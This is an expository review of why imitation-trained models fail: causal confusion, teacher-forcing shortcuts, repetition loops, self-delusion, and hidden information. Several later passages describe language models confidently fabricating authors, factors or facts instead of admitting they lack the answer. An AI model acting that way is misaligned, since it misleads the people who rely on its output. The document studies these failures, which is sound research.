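Guo and colleagues describe a failure that they say no amount of data can fix. In their setup, a large robot model stays fixed, an operator takes over when it errs, and a small network learns to predict the correction, defined as the operator's action minus the model's. If the model outputs a gripper movement of 5 millimeters and the operator moves it 3, the correction is −2. A small network that receives the model's action as input can produce the −5 by negating that input, but it must still learn the operator's full action, 3, from the camera images. They prove that learning the correction is then equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch.

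They solve this by withholding the large model's action from the small network. With two hours of human data, this raised success at inserting a plug into a socket from 10% to 53%. But the theorem is weaker evidence for causal confusion than they suggest. With enough data, a clone of the operator would insert the plug correctly, so the theorem mainly shows that the small network fails to use what the large one has already learned.

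### Can static text show what causes what?

Hidden causes, which Spencer and colleagues could treat as a special case, are normal in pretraining. A news report, for example, contains little of what the reporter saw, whereas a driver's camera shows much of what the driver responded to.

Kirk and Krueger (2022), in *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis*, argue that adding more data doesn't solve this problem. In their example, people wear shorts and buy ice cream when it is sunny, and the model's data don't include the weather. Someone in shorts buys ice cream with a probability of 90% on a sunny day and 25% on any other day. If s is the share of shorts-wearing days that are sunny, then

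P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.9s + 0.25(1 − s).

The answer is 77% in a town where s is 0.8 and 38% in a town where s is 0.2. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both learns the average, 57.5%, which is wrong for each town. More data from the second town only shifts that average, unless the data also indicate which town each record comes from.

Mistaking a correlation for a cause is more serious when someone acts on the prediction. People wearing shorts is a good sign that ice cream is selling, but a seller who handed out free shorts wouldn't sell more ice cream. Kirk and Krueger worry about this error in language models because developers train them to predict static text and then use them to make decisions. They leave open whether later training fixes the problem, and call for tests of whether large models are causally confused and whether scale reduces the confusion.

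The example fits a two-column spreadsheet better than it fits internet text. Text about people in shorts often also mentions beaches, months and place names, from which a model can infer the weather. The model can't run an experiment to check that inference, but it can still treat the two towns differently.

Another reply is that compression favours the causal explanation. A rule that shorts lead to ice cream needs exceptions for joggers, people who have run out of clean trousers and schoolboys in winter. A model in which the sun influences both choices covers these cases with a shorter description, and its advantage over the shallow rule should grow with the data. This is plausible if training finds the shortest explanation, but in the path-finding task discussed below, training misses a simple and correct one. A good predictor may also keep the correlation alongside the causal knowledge,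 since both help to predict what people write.

### Learning to experiment by reading

The most persuasive reply is that text records interventions as well as observations. People write about experiments, repairs and failed attempts, and they explain why things happened. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an imitator can learn from such records how to discover causes for itself.

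Their simplest task had five variables, A to E, with a new network of causes in every episode. The expert first changed each variable in turn to see its effects, then used the results to raise a chosen variable as far as possible. In one test, D was the strongest influence on E, though it had never influenced E in the training records, even indirectly. The clone ran the experiments, found the new connection and used it, earning close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the optimal strategy more closely than strategies based on correlations did.

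The clone had never encountered this causal link in its training data. It had learned a procedure for finding causal links, which it could use because it was allowed to intervene during the test. This is an exception to the claim that passive learners acquire only correlations, although the training records had to contain an expert's interventions.

Explanations can also determine which reason a learner picks up when the expert's actions fit several. In another experiment, the rewarded object differed from the others in color, shape and texture, so the expert's choices didn't show which feature mattered. Some learners also had to predict sentences about the object's shape, and others had to predict sentences about its texture. When Lampinen and colleagues later separated the features, each learner chose according to the feature its explanations had described.

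They then tried a text version on Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters. One of three features determined which object earned a reward, and the model could alter objects to find out which feature mattered. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the deciding feature was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could solve new problems that depended on the third feature, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

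This is the most direct evidence that next-token prediction can teach a transferable causal strategy, but it is limited. Lampinen and colleagues selected the worked examples by how well they performed on the two familiar features, and the model chose from a short list of actions. Following a demonstrated method of experimenting is also easier than recognizing, unprompted, that a familiar correlation is misleading. Lampinen and colleagues stress that confounding remains a challenge for passive learners.

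### Are larger imitators less confused?

Yue and colleagues used video games to study whether imitators learn the wrong reasons for an action. They recorded over 8,300 hours of human play and trained policies with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters to produce keyboard and mouse actions from the screen and past actions.

They began with a toy version of the brake-light problem. The input contained an obstacle signal, a light showing whether the brake was on in the previous step, and three random numbers. After training, they compared the probability of braking for an obstacle with the light off and for a light with no obstacle:

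c = log p(brake | obstacle, no light) − log p(brake | light, no obstacle).

A policy that relies only on the obstacle has a very large c. Deeper networks reached high values of c faster, which fits the argument of Spencer and colleagues, because the recordings do contain the informative frames in which an obstacle has just appeared or disappeared. A network with no hidden layers made no progress, even though it could represent the right policy. This is strange because training such a network with the usual log loss is an easy optimization problem, and the result may reflect the training settings more than depth.

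The large policies needed a different measure, so Yue and colleagues replaced about half of the frames with frames from another scene in the same game, left the record of actions unchanged, and measured how much the predictions changed. A larger change means that the policy relies more on the screen. This score generally rose with model size and the amount of data, except in the smallest dataset (30 million frames).

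The result is encouraging, but the score doesn't measure whether a model responds to the relevant parts of the screen. A policy that relied on a brake light on the screen would score well. More confident predictions could also raise the score, because they may change more when the frames do, and the score kept rising even after models began to overfit. Performance in play would be better evidence, but the gains there were small. The largest model completed a hovercraft course in 36.8 seconds on average (standard deviation 2.9), and the smallest in 41.1 seconds (standard deviation 8.8).

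Yue and colleagues also found a drawback to hiding past actions. Policies that received past actions played more like people, holding a key down over several frames before changing. The previous action is a legitimate cue as well as a shortcut. This is even truer in text, where a writer's next word depends on the words already written.

Increasing model size doesn't always help. In *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict which behavior people prefer and found that the results were sensitive to spurious features and not robust to increases in model size. They studied robot control with limited preference data, which Kirk and Krueger consider too narrow a setting to generalize from. Together, the two studies suggest that extra capacity helps only when there is enough data to tell the cues apart.

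### Reading the plan off the answer

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task in which teacher forcing itself provides a cue that a model can wrongly rely on. Several paths lead away from a starting point, and only one reaches the goal. For example, the paths might be 7→3→9→4 and 7→5→2→8. The prompt lists the connections in random order, then gives the start, 7, and the goal, 8. The correct answer is 7, 5, 2, 8.

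The only difficult choice is between 3 and 5. A simple way to make it is to work backward from the goal, since 2 leads to 8, 5 leads to 2, and 7 leads to 5. But once teacher forcing has revealed the 5, the model can find the connection that starts with 5 and copy the number it leads to. The same lookup gives every later number. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

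Although the lookup is correct, once the model has learned it, the model learns nothing more about working backward from the later numbers. It can learn that only from the first choice. Suppose there are 10 candidate operations for each of five backward steps. Only one of the 100,000 possible combinations reliably gives the right first choice, and a combination with four correct steps does no better than a guess. Training therefore cannot reach the solution through gradual improvement.

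The experimental results fit this explanation. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba (which has a different architecture) on 200,000 examples. On new problems of the same shape, all three chose a path at random, so they were right about half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. When the experimenters supplied a wrong first step, the models almost always followed that path to its end.

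Reversing the answer largely solved the problem. If the model has to write 8, 2, 5, 7, every step is a lookup, and even models trained from scratch learned the task. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried *teacherless* training, which replaces the revealed answer with dummy tokens and has the model predict all the numbers from the prompt. Most models couldn't fit even the training examples this way, but on some of the easier graphs, models learned to solve new problems. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) treats these inconsistent successes as further evidence that teacher forcing causes the failure.

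In this task, the answer is wrong from the first choice, and every later step is a correct lookup along the wrong path, so errors don't accumulate. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) nevertheless connects the failure with exposure bias, because a model that never learned the first choice will get it wrong and then continue from its own mistake.

The easy cue harms learning by removing the training signal for the difficult one. This isn't causal confusion in the strict sense either, because 5 does determine that 2 comes next. The training objective isn't at fault, because a model that plans correctly has a lower log loss than one that guesses between two paths, by about 0.69 nats per answer. Maximum likelihood would therefore select the correct model if training could find it. Foster and colleagues expected this kind of difficulty in learning the distribution to be the real source of trouble.

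People often plan the end of a text before they write the beginning. A crime novelist, for example, knows who the murderer is when she plants the first clue. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on such stories would introduce conflicts at random and then force a resolution to fit, but they didn't test this. They also note that their result is compatible with the success of written reasoning. A model that reasons in writing could trace the path back from the goal before answering. Novelists rarely publish their plans with their novels, so pretraining gives the model few examples of this.

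### Repetition loops

Language models sometimes write the same sentence over and over, as GPT-2 tended to do in an experiment by Arora and colleagues when it always chose its most probable token. These loops look like the copycat problem. A language model meets one condition for that problem because it has access to its previous actions, which make up its whole context after the prompt. The other condition, that consecutive actions in the training data are usually alike, holds only partly. People seldom write the same word twice in a row, but they do repeat whole phrases in songs, lists and legal forms.

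A model can get stuck in a loop even if it has learned exactly how often people repeat themselves. Suppose that when a phrase has appeared three or more times in a row in human text, it appears again 80% of the time. A perfect model that samples its tokens will add four more repetitions on average and then move on, but one that always takes the most probable continuation will never stop, because another repetition is always the most probable continuation, just as staying stopped is always the most probable action for the car with the brake light.

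Loops may also come from a copycat habit or from unfamiliar contexts. An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by comparing the probability the model assigns to another repetition with how often people repeat themselves.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Always taking the most probable token | The model's probabilities match human frequencies, and with ordinary sampling loops are no more common than in human text |
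| Copycat habit | In human text, the model gives repetition too much probability where the reason for it has ended, such as after the last line of a chorus |
| Unfamiliar contexts | The probabilities are right in human text but too high after text the model wrote itself |

A copycat driver, which repeats its previous action, is right in 99% of frames but wrong when the action needs to change. A language model with the same problem could still have excellent average accuracy on repeated text, so it matters where accuracy is measured.

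### How much of the evidence concerns language models?

The standard demonstrations of causal confusion and the 2026 results on scale come from robots, driving and games. Only the Chinchilla test and the path-finding experiments used language models. Chinchilla succeeded at a causal task when it had good examples, while the path-finding models failed at an artificial problem for a related but different reason. Neither tested for misleading cues in ordinary prose.

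Such a test would be fairly easy to run with restaurant reviews, where complaints about slow service probably often accompany complaints about the food. An experimenter could edit reviews to describe slow service but excellent food, then have people and a base model fill in the food rating. If the model's ratings were consistently lower than people's, the model would be relying on the service where people rely on the food. Repeating the test with models of different sizes would show whether the improvement that Yue and colleagues found in games extends to text.

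## Why does an imitator take its own guess as evidence?

A tourist who picks a restaurant at random learns nothing about it from his own choice. A behavior clone in his position would treat the choice as evidence that the restaurant is good, as if a local had made it, because its training data contained only locals' choices. This error is called self-delusion, and it follows from Bayes' rule in a few lines.

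### Two boxes

In the example of the prize and the frog, let θ be the number of the box with the prize, a the box that somebody opens, and o what is inside. The prize is equally likely to be in either box, and the expert always opens the right one. If the expert opens box 1, the probability that the prize is there is

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1.

The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were in box 1 and if it were in box 2, respectively. A model that has learned from the expert's records makes the same prediction after picking a box at random, though the chance that the prize is in that box is then only one half.

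Ortega and colleagues correct this by treating the model's choice as an intervention. The location of the prize had no influence on a random pick, so P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) is still one half, and so is the predicted chance of a prize. The general formulas are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a),

where ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1 over all values of θ. The formulas differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have chosen a. This factor belongs in the calculation if an expert made the choice, and should be dropped if the model did. The factor P(o | θ, a) stays in both, so the model can still learn from what it finds in the box.

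Suppose the model opens box 1 and finds a frog. The second formula correctly implies that the prize is in box 2. The first gives zero divided by zero, because nobody in the records ever opened a box and found a frog. Training therefore doesn't determine what the model will predict next.

### One round with five slot machines

Because experts are rarely perfect and one result is seldom conclusive, Ortega and colleagues also consider a *five-armed bandit*, a row of five slot machines ("arms"). The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. The model sees the pulls and payouts, but not which arm is best.

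Suppose the model begins by pulling arm 3 and wins nothing.

| | Arm 3 is best | Another given arm is best |
|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probability that the expert would pull arm 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Probability that arm 3 doesn't pay out | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Product of all three | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| Product without the expert's choice | 0.05 | 0.15 |

There are four other arms, so conditioning on the pull gives arm 3 a probability of 0.03 / (0.03 + 4 × 0.015), or 1/3. Treating the pull as an intervention gives 0.05 / (0.05 + 4 × 0.15), or 1/13. Both calculations started from 1/5, so the first raises arm 3's probability even though the only evidence from the world was a failure. The model then pulls arm 3 again with a probability of 27%, compared with 14% if it treats the earlier pull as an intervention.

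Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for 20 rounds. In the last ten rounds of each run, the version that conditioned on its own pulls chose the best arm 0, 10 and 0 times, while the version that treated its pulls as interventions chose it 9, 8 and 8 times. In one run, the conditioning version pulled a bad arm 19 times out of 20, although that arm paid out only five times.

### Why failures don't correct the belief

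Suppose arm 1 is really the best, and consider the odds of arm 3 against arm 1. The expert pulls the best arm six times as often as any other given arm, so each pull of arm 3 adds ln 6, or 1.79 nats, to the log-odds in favor of arm 3. A payout then triples the odds, and a failure divides them by three. Since a bad arm pays out a quarter of the time, the average effect of the result is

0.25 × ln 3 − 0.75 × ln 3 = −0.55 nats.

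Each pull therefore adds 1.24 nats on average in favor of the wrong arm. Even a pull that wins nothing doubles the odds for that arm, because the pull itself multiplies them by six and the failure divides them by three.

The model also sometimes pulls arm 1, which it counts as evidence against its false belief in arm 3. But when it is almost certain of arm 3, it pulls that arm 60% of the time and arm 1 only 10%, so the log-odds still move toward arm 3 by an average of 0.51 nats per round. If the model treated its pulls as interventions, the log-odds would move away from arm 3 by 0.38 nats per round, and the false belief would eventually disappear.

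The calculation also shows when the model will recover from a false belief. In this bandit, a false belief can persist because the expert's preference for the best arm (6 to 1) is stronger than the evidence from a single result (3 to 1). With this expert, the results would correct the belief in the long run only if the best arm paid out more than about 86% of the time and the others less than about 14%.

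Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, found such a threshold in simulations. They varied the error rates of the expert and the feedback, and checked the learners after 2,000 rounds. A small change in either rate could decide whether the clone matched the expert or repeated its first choice forever, which they call *latching*. A latched clone was right in a fifth of episodes, no better than chance. Learners that treated their own choices as interventions matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information.

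A more reliable expert makes the delusion worse. If the expert never errs, the clone becomes certain after a single pull that its guess was right, and no amount of noisy feedback can change its belief. Swamy and colleagues likewise found that clones of less accurate experts coped with a wider range of feedback.

### Why more data doesn't help

Training with the log loss rewards a model for predicting the expert's next action from the record so far. The expert's earlier pulls are excellent evidence of that action, so a model that ignored them would have a higher loss. Training therefore pushes the model toward the formula that includes P(a | θ), and more data or a larger network brings it closer.

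*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) confirmed this with a neural network that cloned the bandit expert. The network trained on new recordings at every update, so it could not run short of data. It learned almost exactly the probabilities that the conditioning formula gives. When it chose arms itself, it did much worse than the expert, as the formula predicts.

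They also tested three simulated control tasks with unlimited data: a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls might be swapped, a running robot with a hidden target speed, and a four-legged robot with a hidden goal. The clones did much worse than identical networks that were given the hidden information. Most of this gap came from how the clones used what they had seen, since DAgger quickly brought learners without the hidden information close to the informed networks.

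No method could find the right answer in the two-box case from the records alone. If a host waited until somebody chose a box and then secretly put the prize in it, the records would look the same, but a model would be correct to predict a prize in whichever box it chose. Ortega and colleagues point out that evaluating an intervention requires knowing what causes what, which here means knowing whether the prize was in place before the choice.

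Recordings of the bandit contain more information, because the expert tries every arm and each recording shows the rewards each arm gives. Vuorio and colleagues prove that demonstrations alone can be enough here. Their method estimates the expert's habits and the world's responses separately for each recording, then gives more weight to recordings whose responses match what the learner has seen. The proof assumes that θ stays fixed within an episode, that every action occurs infinitely often in every situation, and that there are infinitely many demonstrations of infinite length. Ordinary behavior cloning doesn't separate habits from responses, so even this much data wouldn't correct its mistake.

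Hiding the past from the clone isn't a good solution either. A learner needs some memory of its actions and their results to work out θ. But when Swamy and colleagues gave clones of a running robot the last five steps as input, the clones did worse than those that saw only the current step. Learners trained with DAgger did not show a similarly sharp drop.

### When the context reveals the hidden variable

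The delusion disappears if the learner's input already determines θ. If a label shows which box holds the prize, opening the other box doesn't change the model's prediction, because no uncertainty about the prize's location remains. Conditioning and intervening then give the same prediction. They also do so if the expert's choice doesn't depend on θ, since P(a | θ) is then the same for every θ.

Counting its own pull as evidence misleads the model less when earlier rounds have provided more information about which arm is best. Suppose those rounds have made it 99% likely that arm 1 is best and left 0.25% for each of the others. If the model now pulls arm 3 and counts the pull as evidence, the probability that arm 3 is best rises to only 1.5%.

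Vuorio and colleagues give an example from driving. People who have heard the weather forecast slow down when they expect ice, even if they can't see any. A self-driving car that imitates them without the forecast could infer from its own high speed that there is no ice. If its camera clearly shows the ice, its speed adds no information. Large delusions are therefore most likely when the expert acts decisively on information that the learner gets from its surroundings slowly or not at all.

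### How it differs from the other two failures

A causally confused learner has the real cause of the expert's action in its input but makes a wrong inference. In self-delusion, the input lacks that cause, and the learner's inference is correct for every recorded action.

Both failures can occur together, as in the car with imperfect vision that stays stopped because its brake light is on. This may be why researchers classify them differently. Swamy and colleagues treat latching, self-delusion and the copycat problem as the same effect, and cite cases from research on self-driving cars in which clones repeated their steering, braking or acceleration. Vuorio and colleagues keep self-delusion separate from causal confusion because only self-delusion involves a hidden variable.

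Self-delusion occurs even if every probability is exact, unlike the harm from exposure bias. Ortega and colleagues note that if nothing is hidden from the learner, DAgger's advantage over cloning shrinks as the learner's predictions become exact. If something is hidden, the learner still needs corrections from an expert who knows θ, a method they call *counterfactual teaching*.

The guarantee that Foster and colleagues proved for behavior cloning doesn't apply here either. It assumes that the clone and the expert produce the same episode until their actions first differ. In the two-box case, both can open box 1, but only the clone can find a frog there, so their episodes can differ even though they took the same action.

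### A statistician and her simulated data

The idea goes back to Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*. They imagine a statistician who fits a model to data and then uses the model to simulate a new dataset. She would never add the simulated data to the real data and refit the model, because the simulated data contain only what was already in the model.

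Now suppose the source of the real data receives her simulation and sends back new data that depend on it. She can't ignore the simulation any more, because she needs it to interpret the reply. But she still mustn't count it as evidence about the source. She therefore uses the simulated data only as something the reply is conditioned on, like a in P(o | θ, a).

From this, Ortega and Braun derived the *Bayesian control rule*. An agent following the rule keeps a list of possible worlds, each paired with a suitable policy, and updates their probabilities only after an observation. To act, it picks a world at random according to these probabilities and follows the policy for that world. In their simulation with two possible worlds, an agent that also updated on its own actions sometimes became certain of the wrong world, while an agent using the control rule always identified the right one.

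*A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008), a longer paper by the same pair, acknowledges the objection that control engineers have long designed adaptive systems without worrying about causality. Ortega and colleagues later explained why this works. A standard control model treats an action as a setting that determines which observations are likely, and assigns no probability to the action itself, so the factor P(a | θ) never appears. It does appear when one model predicts both actions and observations, as a language model does.

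The control rule prevents false inferences, but it doesn't make an agent explore efficiently. In one example from the longer paper, an optimal controller identifies its environment in k steps. An agent following the rule chooses between two actions at random until it learns more, and takes exponentially longer.

### Is this the problem that causal imitation learning studies?

*Causal imitation learning* is the study of when a learner can match an expert who had information that the recordings lack. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim 2022, first appeared 2020) gives the example of drones that film traffic from above. The film shows the cars' positions and speeds but not their tail lights, which the drivers also respond to. In a simplified version with two actions, the drivers always choose correctly and score 1. A clone that reproduces their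 choices perfectly, given what the film shows, scores 0.5.

They also prove exactly when imitation is possible, given a diagram of what influences what. The learner must be able to see a set of variables that accounts for every influence shared by the expert's action and the outcome. Once those variables are fixed, the expert's action gives no information about the outcome except through its effects. The two-box case fails this test because the expert's choice of box 1 also shows where the prize was.

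This paper had already described the same problem that Ortega and colleagues describe, according to Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. The cause is the same, a hidden variable that influences both the expert's action and the outcome, but the consequences differ. The clone in the traffic example makes a single decision and never updates on it. It scores 0.5 because it lacks information, just as any model without the expert's knowledge finds the prize half the time. The delusion is the further mistake of expecting to find the prize every time, which can ruin later decisions that would otherwise improve with experience.

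Experience could help if the hidden variable stays the same for long enough. The best arm is fixed for a whole episode, so a learner can find it by trial and error. But a tail light may change from one moment to the next, and Swamy and colleagues note that the history is then of little use. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) brings several such settings into one framework, which separates variables that only the expert sees, like the location of the prize, from disturbances that neither the expert nor the imitator sees.

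The fault also matters in long tasks. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) tested imitators in various environments with hidden variables. Every method that ignored causality failed to learn meaningful behavior. The paper's own methods, which use a causal diagram to choose the inputs, sometimes outperformed the expert.

### Letting only the world's responses count

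Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, builds a general theory of agents on the intervention rule. Its hypotheses are computer programs that could generate the entire exchange between an agent and the world, and shorter programs start with more weight. Each program p assigns probabilities both to the agent's actions and to the world's responses. After an action a and a response o, the weights change as follows:

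new weight of p ∝ old weight of p × P(o | p, history, do(a)).

To act, the agent picks a program at random according to the weights and does what that program would do in its place. The action alone does not change the weights.

Suppose two equally weighted programs predict the same responses from the world, but one takes action A 90% of the time and the other 10%. If the agent happened to take A and counted this as evidence, the first program's weight would rise from 50% to 90%, and the chance of taking A again from 50% to 82%. The agent would develop a habit without having learned anything about the world. Under Ortega's rule, both weights stay at 50%.

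Under this rule, the agent can never find out which of several programs acts correctly if they all predict the same responses. Ortega's solution is to have the world sometimes write the agent's part, as a teacher might complete some exercises for a student and leave others blank. Before each turn, something like a coin toss decides who will write, and the agent makes its prediction without knowing the result. Whatever the world writes counts as evidence. The agent uses the same prediction when it writes its own part, so this evidence also improves its actions.

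Under these conditions, Ortega proves that the agent's total expected divergence from what the world would have written in its place is at most r · C, however long the exchange lasts. Here r is the highest odds that a turn goes to the agent, and C is minus the natural logarithm of the true program's starting weight. If the true program is 1,000 bits long and a fair coin decides who takes each turn, the limit is 693 nats. If each turn also has only one right answer, the agent will make at most 693 mistakes in total, on average. If nine turns in ten go to the agent, the limit rises to about 6,240 nats.

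No computer could run this agent exactly, and Ortega does not claim that it would be safe or earn high rewards. The guarantee fails if whoever assigns the turns takes the hidden answer into account, for example by having the teacher complete only the easy exercises. It can also fail if the agent can tell in advance who will write, because it may then learn one pattern for the world's turns and another for its own. Chat transcripts provide that information because they label every turn with its speaker.

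## What goes wrong when the writers knew more than the model?

A language model can invent a fact, treat it as known for the rest of the text, and still write exactly as people do. If its next-token probabilities all match those of human writing, then by the chain rule of probability it is as likely as people are to produce any complete text, regardless of what the writers knew but left out. This self-delusion can therefore make a text false and lead to worse outcomes for people who rely on it, even when the model's writing is statistically identical to human writing.

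### A guessed author

Suppose half of the book reviews that open with "I finished this novel on the train, and its author" are about a novel by Adams, and half are about one by Baker. Each reviewer knew which book they were reviewing. A perfect model that continues this opening writes "Adams" half the time, then continues as reviewers of Adams do, comparing the book with her earlier work and praising the dialogue she is known for. Across thousands of these reviews, each author would appear as often as in human reviews, and no review would contradict itself. But if a customer asks the model to finish a review of the book in his bag, it names the wrong author half the time, and whatever it writes based on that name is wrong too.

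A person who makes up an author's name remembers doing so. A model could in principle detect that its probabilities were evenly split between possible names when the name appeared, but they are just as evenly split when a well-informed reviewer writes the name. The split therefore doesn't show whether the model or the reviewer chose it.

Esanu argues in *Scrutinizing the foundations* that self-delusion could lead language models to a "private language" that drifts further and further from human language. By the chain rule, this can happen only if the model's probabilities are wrong or something outside the model contributes to the text. Ortega and colleagues begin their paper with an imagined conversation in which a customer contributes. A restaurant's AI says cheeseburgers are on the menu, the customer says it's tacos, and the AI agrees. When the customer asks again, the AI goes back to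 cheeseburgers. People who describe a menu can usually see it, so human text contains few conversations like this one.

The argument also has little bearing on public facts. If a review gives the novel's title, nearly all human reviewers name the same author. A model that names someone else has departed from the distribution of human text, and anyone can confirm the error in a library catalogue. More training data can reduce such errors, but no amount of it can reveal which book is in the customer's bag.

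### Asking too few questions

A well-informed writer also rarely needs to ask questions, so an imitator learns to ask few. Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, argues that an imitator asks for information only as often as the human did, even if it knows much less. It then guesses at what it doesn't know and acts as confidently as someone who knew the answer.

The reason is visible in the policy that behavior cloning learns. If s is what the model can see and θ is what only the human knew, the clone's policy is an average over the possible values of θ:

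π(a | s) = Σ_θ P(θ | s) · π*(a | s, θ).

Sampling an action from this average is the same as drawing a random value of θ and doing what a human who knew that value would do.

For example, suppose the ticket clerks in a town with two stations know most of their customers, so they ask "Which station?" in 5% of sales and otherwise issue the right ticket. A clone that doesn't know the customers also asks in 5% of sales. In the other 95% it picks a station, and half of those tickets are wrong. If the penalty is 1 for a question and 10 for a wrong ticket, the clone's average penalty is 4.8 per sale. A clerk who didn't know the customers could ask every time, for an average penalty of 1.

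The reverse problem occurs when the model knows more than the human did. Suppose the clerks had to ask everyone because they never saw the customer's booking, but the model's input includes it. The clone still asks everyone, though it already has the answer. Gao considers this less dangerous, since the main harm is wasted effort, but it could lead people to underestimate what the model knows.

Either mistake can also come from a difference in ability, even when the human and the model have the same information. In another of Gao's examples, both are given the same sums and can use a calculator for a small fee. If the model is worse at mental arithmetic but uses the calculator as rarely as the human, it will get more sums wrong.

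Gao argues that people who try to fix this by putting everything the human knew into the context will leave something out, because so much of it is implicit. Gao adds that the omission causes no visible failure, because the model guesses and continues.

This problem is related to self-delusion but separate from it. An agent that followed Ortega and Braun's control rule wouldn't treat its choice of station as evidence about the customer, but it would still issue tickets to random stations in 95% of sales, because it too acts on a random guess.

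### When the model can't do what the writers did

Christiano's *Against mimicry* describes a robot that imitates a human stacking blocks but is slower. The human stacks the blocks in about 3 seconds in 95% of trials and knocks them over in the rest. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the human does. Christiano observes that by many natural measures, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time. A failure matches what the human does in 5% of trials, but the human never stacks the blocks as slowly as the robot would.

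The log loss gives nearly the same result. Suppose the robot can manage the quick stack in at most 1% of trials. The lowest-loss policy then stacks the blocks quickly in 1% of trials and fails in the other 99%. A policy that stacks them quickly in 1% of trials, stacks them slowly in 94% and fails in 5% would be far more useful, but its loss would be 0.15 nats per trial higher.

Imitation is appealing as a safety strategy because a machine that copies its user would never do anything the user wouldn't do. A serious objection is that the machine can't meet this standard if its abilities differ from the user's. Christiano argues that we wouldn't want it to, because the behavior we want in that case is one the user never showed. The machine's actual behavior then depends on how it approximates a goal it can't reach.

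A language model's failure is harder to notice than the robot's because the model can always produce something that looks like success. Suppose 95% of web pages that set a hard factoring problem give the factors, and 5% say that the writer gave up. A model that can't factor the number still gets the lowest loss by starting to list factors 95% of the time. If it said it gave up 95% of the time instead, its loss on that one choice would rise from 0.20 to 2.85 nats. When it does list factors, it writes plausible digits, and a reader would have to multiply the factors to discover that they are wrong.

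Christiano discusses hidden information only briefly. He writes that the human may have inputs the AI lacks, but that the AI can still predict the human's behavior from the inputs it has. He is right about a single decision, but he overlooks that the AI's earlier guess is part of its input for the next one.

### Is predicting a writer harder than being one?

Christiano's robot is less able than the human. Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that training on text can also push a model beyond human ability, because predicting what someone will write can be much harder than writing it.

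Text can be much harder to predict than to write. For example, a writer can produce a web page that lists large numbers with their prime factors just by multiplying primes, but a model has to factor the numbers to predict the page well. If the primes have 50 digits each and the model can't find them, its loss on the first factor is about 110 nats, so learning to factor would reduce its loss sharply. Yudkowsky doesn't expect models to do this for large primes, but the example shows that a model can still lower its training loss by improving after it has matched the writer.

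More ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. The writer of a scientific paper's results section only has to report what happened in the laboratory, but a model has to predict it. An essay may have taken its author days, while the model predicts each word in a fixed number of steps. A person can make up a nonsense word without effort, but a model would have to know a great deal about that person to give the right word a probability of 20%.

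Yudkowsky similarly argues that training requires a model to predict which words people will misspell, not to be bad at spelling itself. He compares the model to an actress who plays an error-prone character by working out which errors the character would make, but who isn't as error-prone herself. A model may therefore be more capable than its text suggests. An experimenter could check this by having a model continue the work of careless and careful writers. Errors that the model was only predicting should disappear with the careful writers, while those it can't avoid should remain.

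Commenters on the post accept that matching a human isn't enough to do the training task perfectly, but several object to stronger conclusions. One points out that the same is true of nearly every task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi. Another notes that we can't infer much about what a particular network will reach from the lowest possible loss. Yudkowsky also expects that models won't think as humans do, but this doesn't follow from the difficulty of the task alone. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) deny that arguments of this kind show that advanced imitators of humans could cause human extinction.

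The arguments of Gao, Christiano and Yudkowsky are compatible because they concern different kinds of hidden information. Sometimes a model can work out what the writer knew, for instance by analyzing the writer's style or factoring a number, and the loss then rewards it for doing so, even beyond human ability. When the answer can't be inferred from the context, as with the book in the bag, greater ability doesn't help. A very capable model could therefore be better than any person at recognizing an author from one page and still make up the name of the book's owner.

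### Training on answers the model doesn't know

Experimenters can test Gao's argument by fine-tuning a model, because they can choose which facts the writer of each answer knew that the model did not. Schulman (2023), a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in the talk *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that behavior cloning is not enough to prevent fabrication. If every training question comes with a confident answer, the model learns to answer confidently, whether or not it knows the fact.

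In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this idea on PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They asked the model each factual question many times, with different example questions in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

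The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped before the model had learned most of them, they did almost no harm. If training continued until the model had memorized everything, it lost some of what it had known before. At that point, a model trained only on unknown facts answered 56% of the easiest test questions correctly, compared with 98% for one trained only on facts it knew well. The damage extended to unrelated questions, so learning the locations of unfamiliar places made the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

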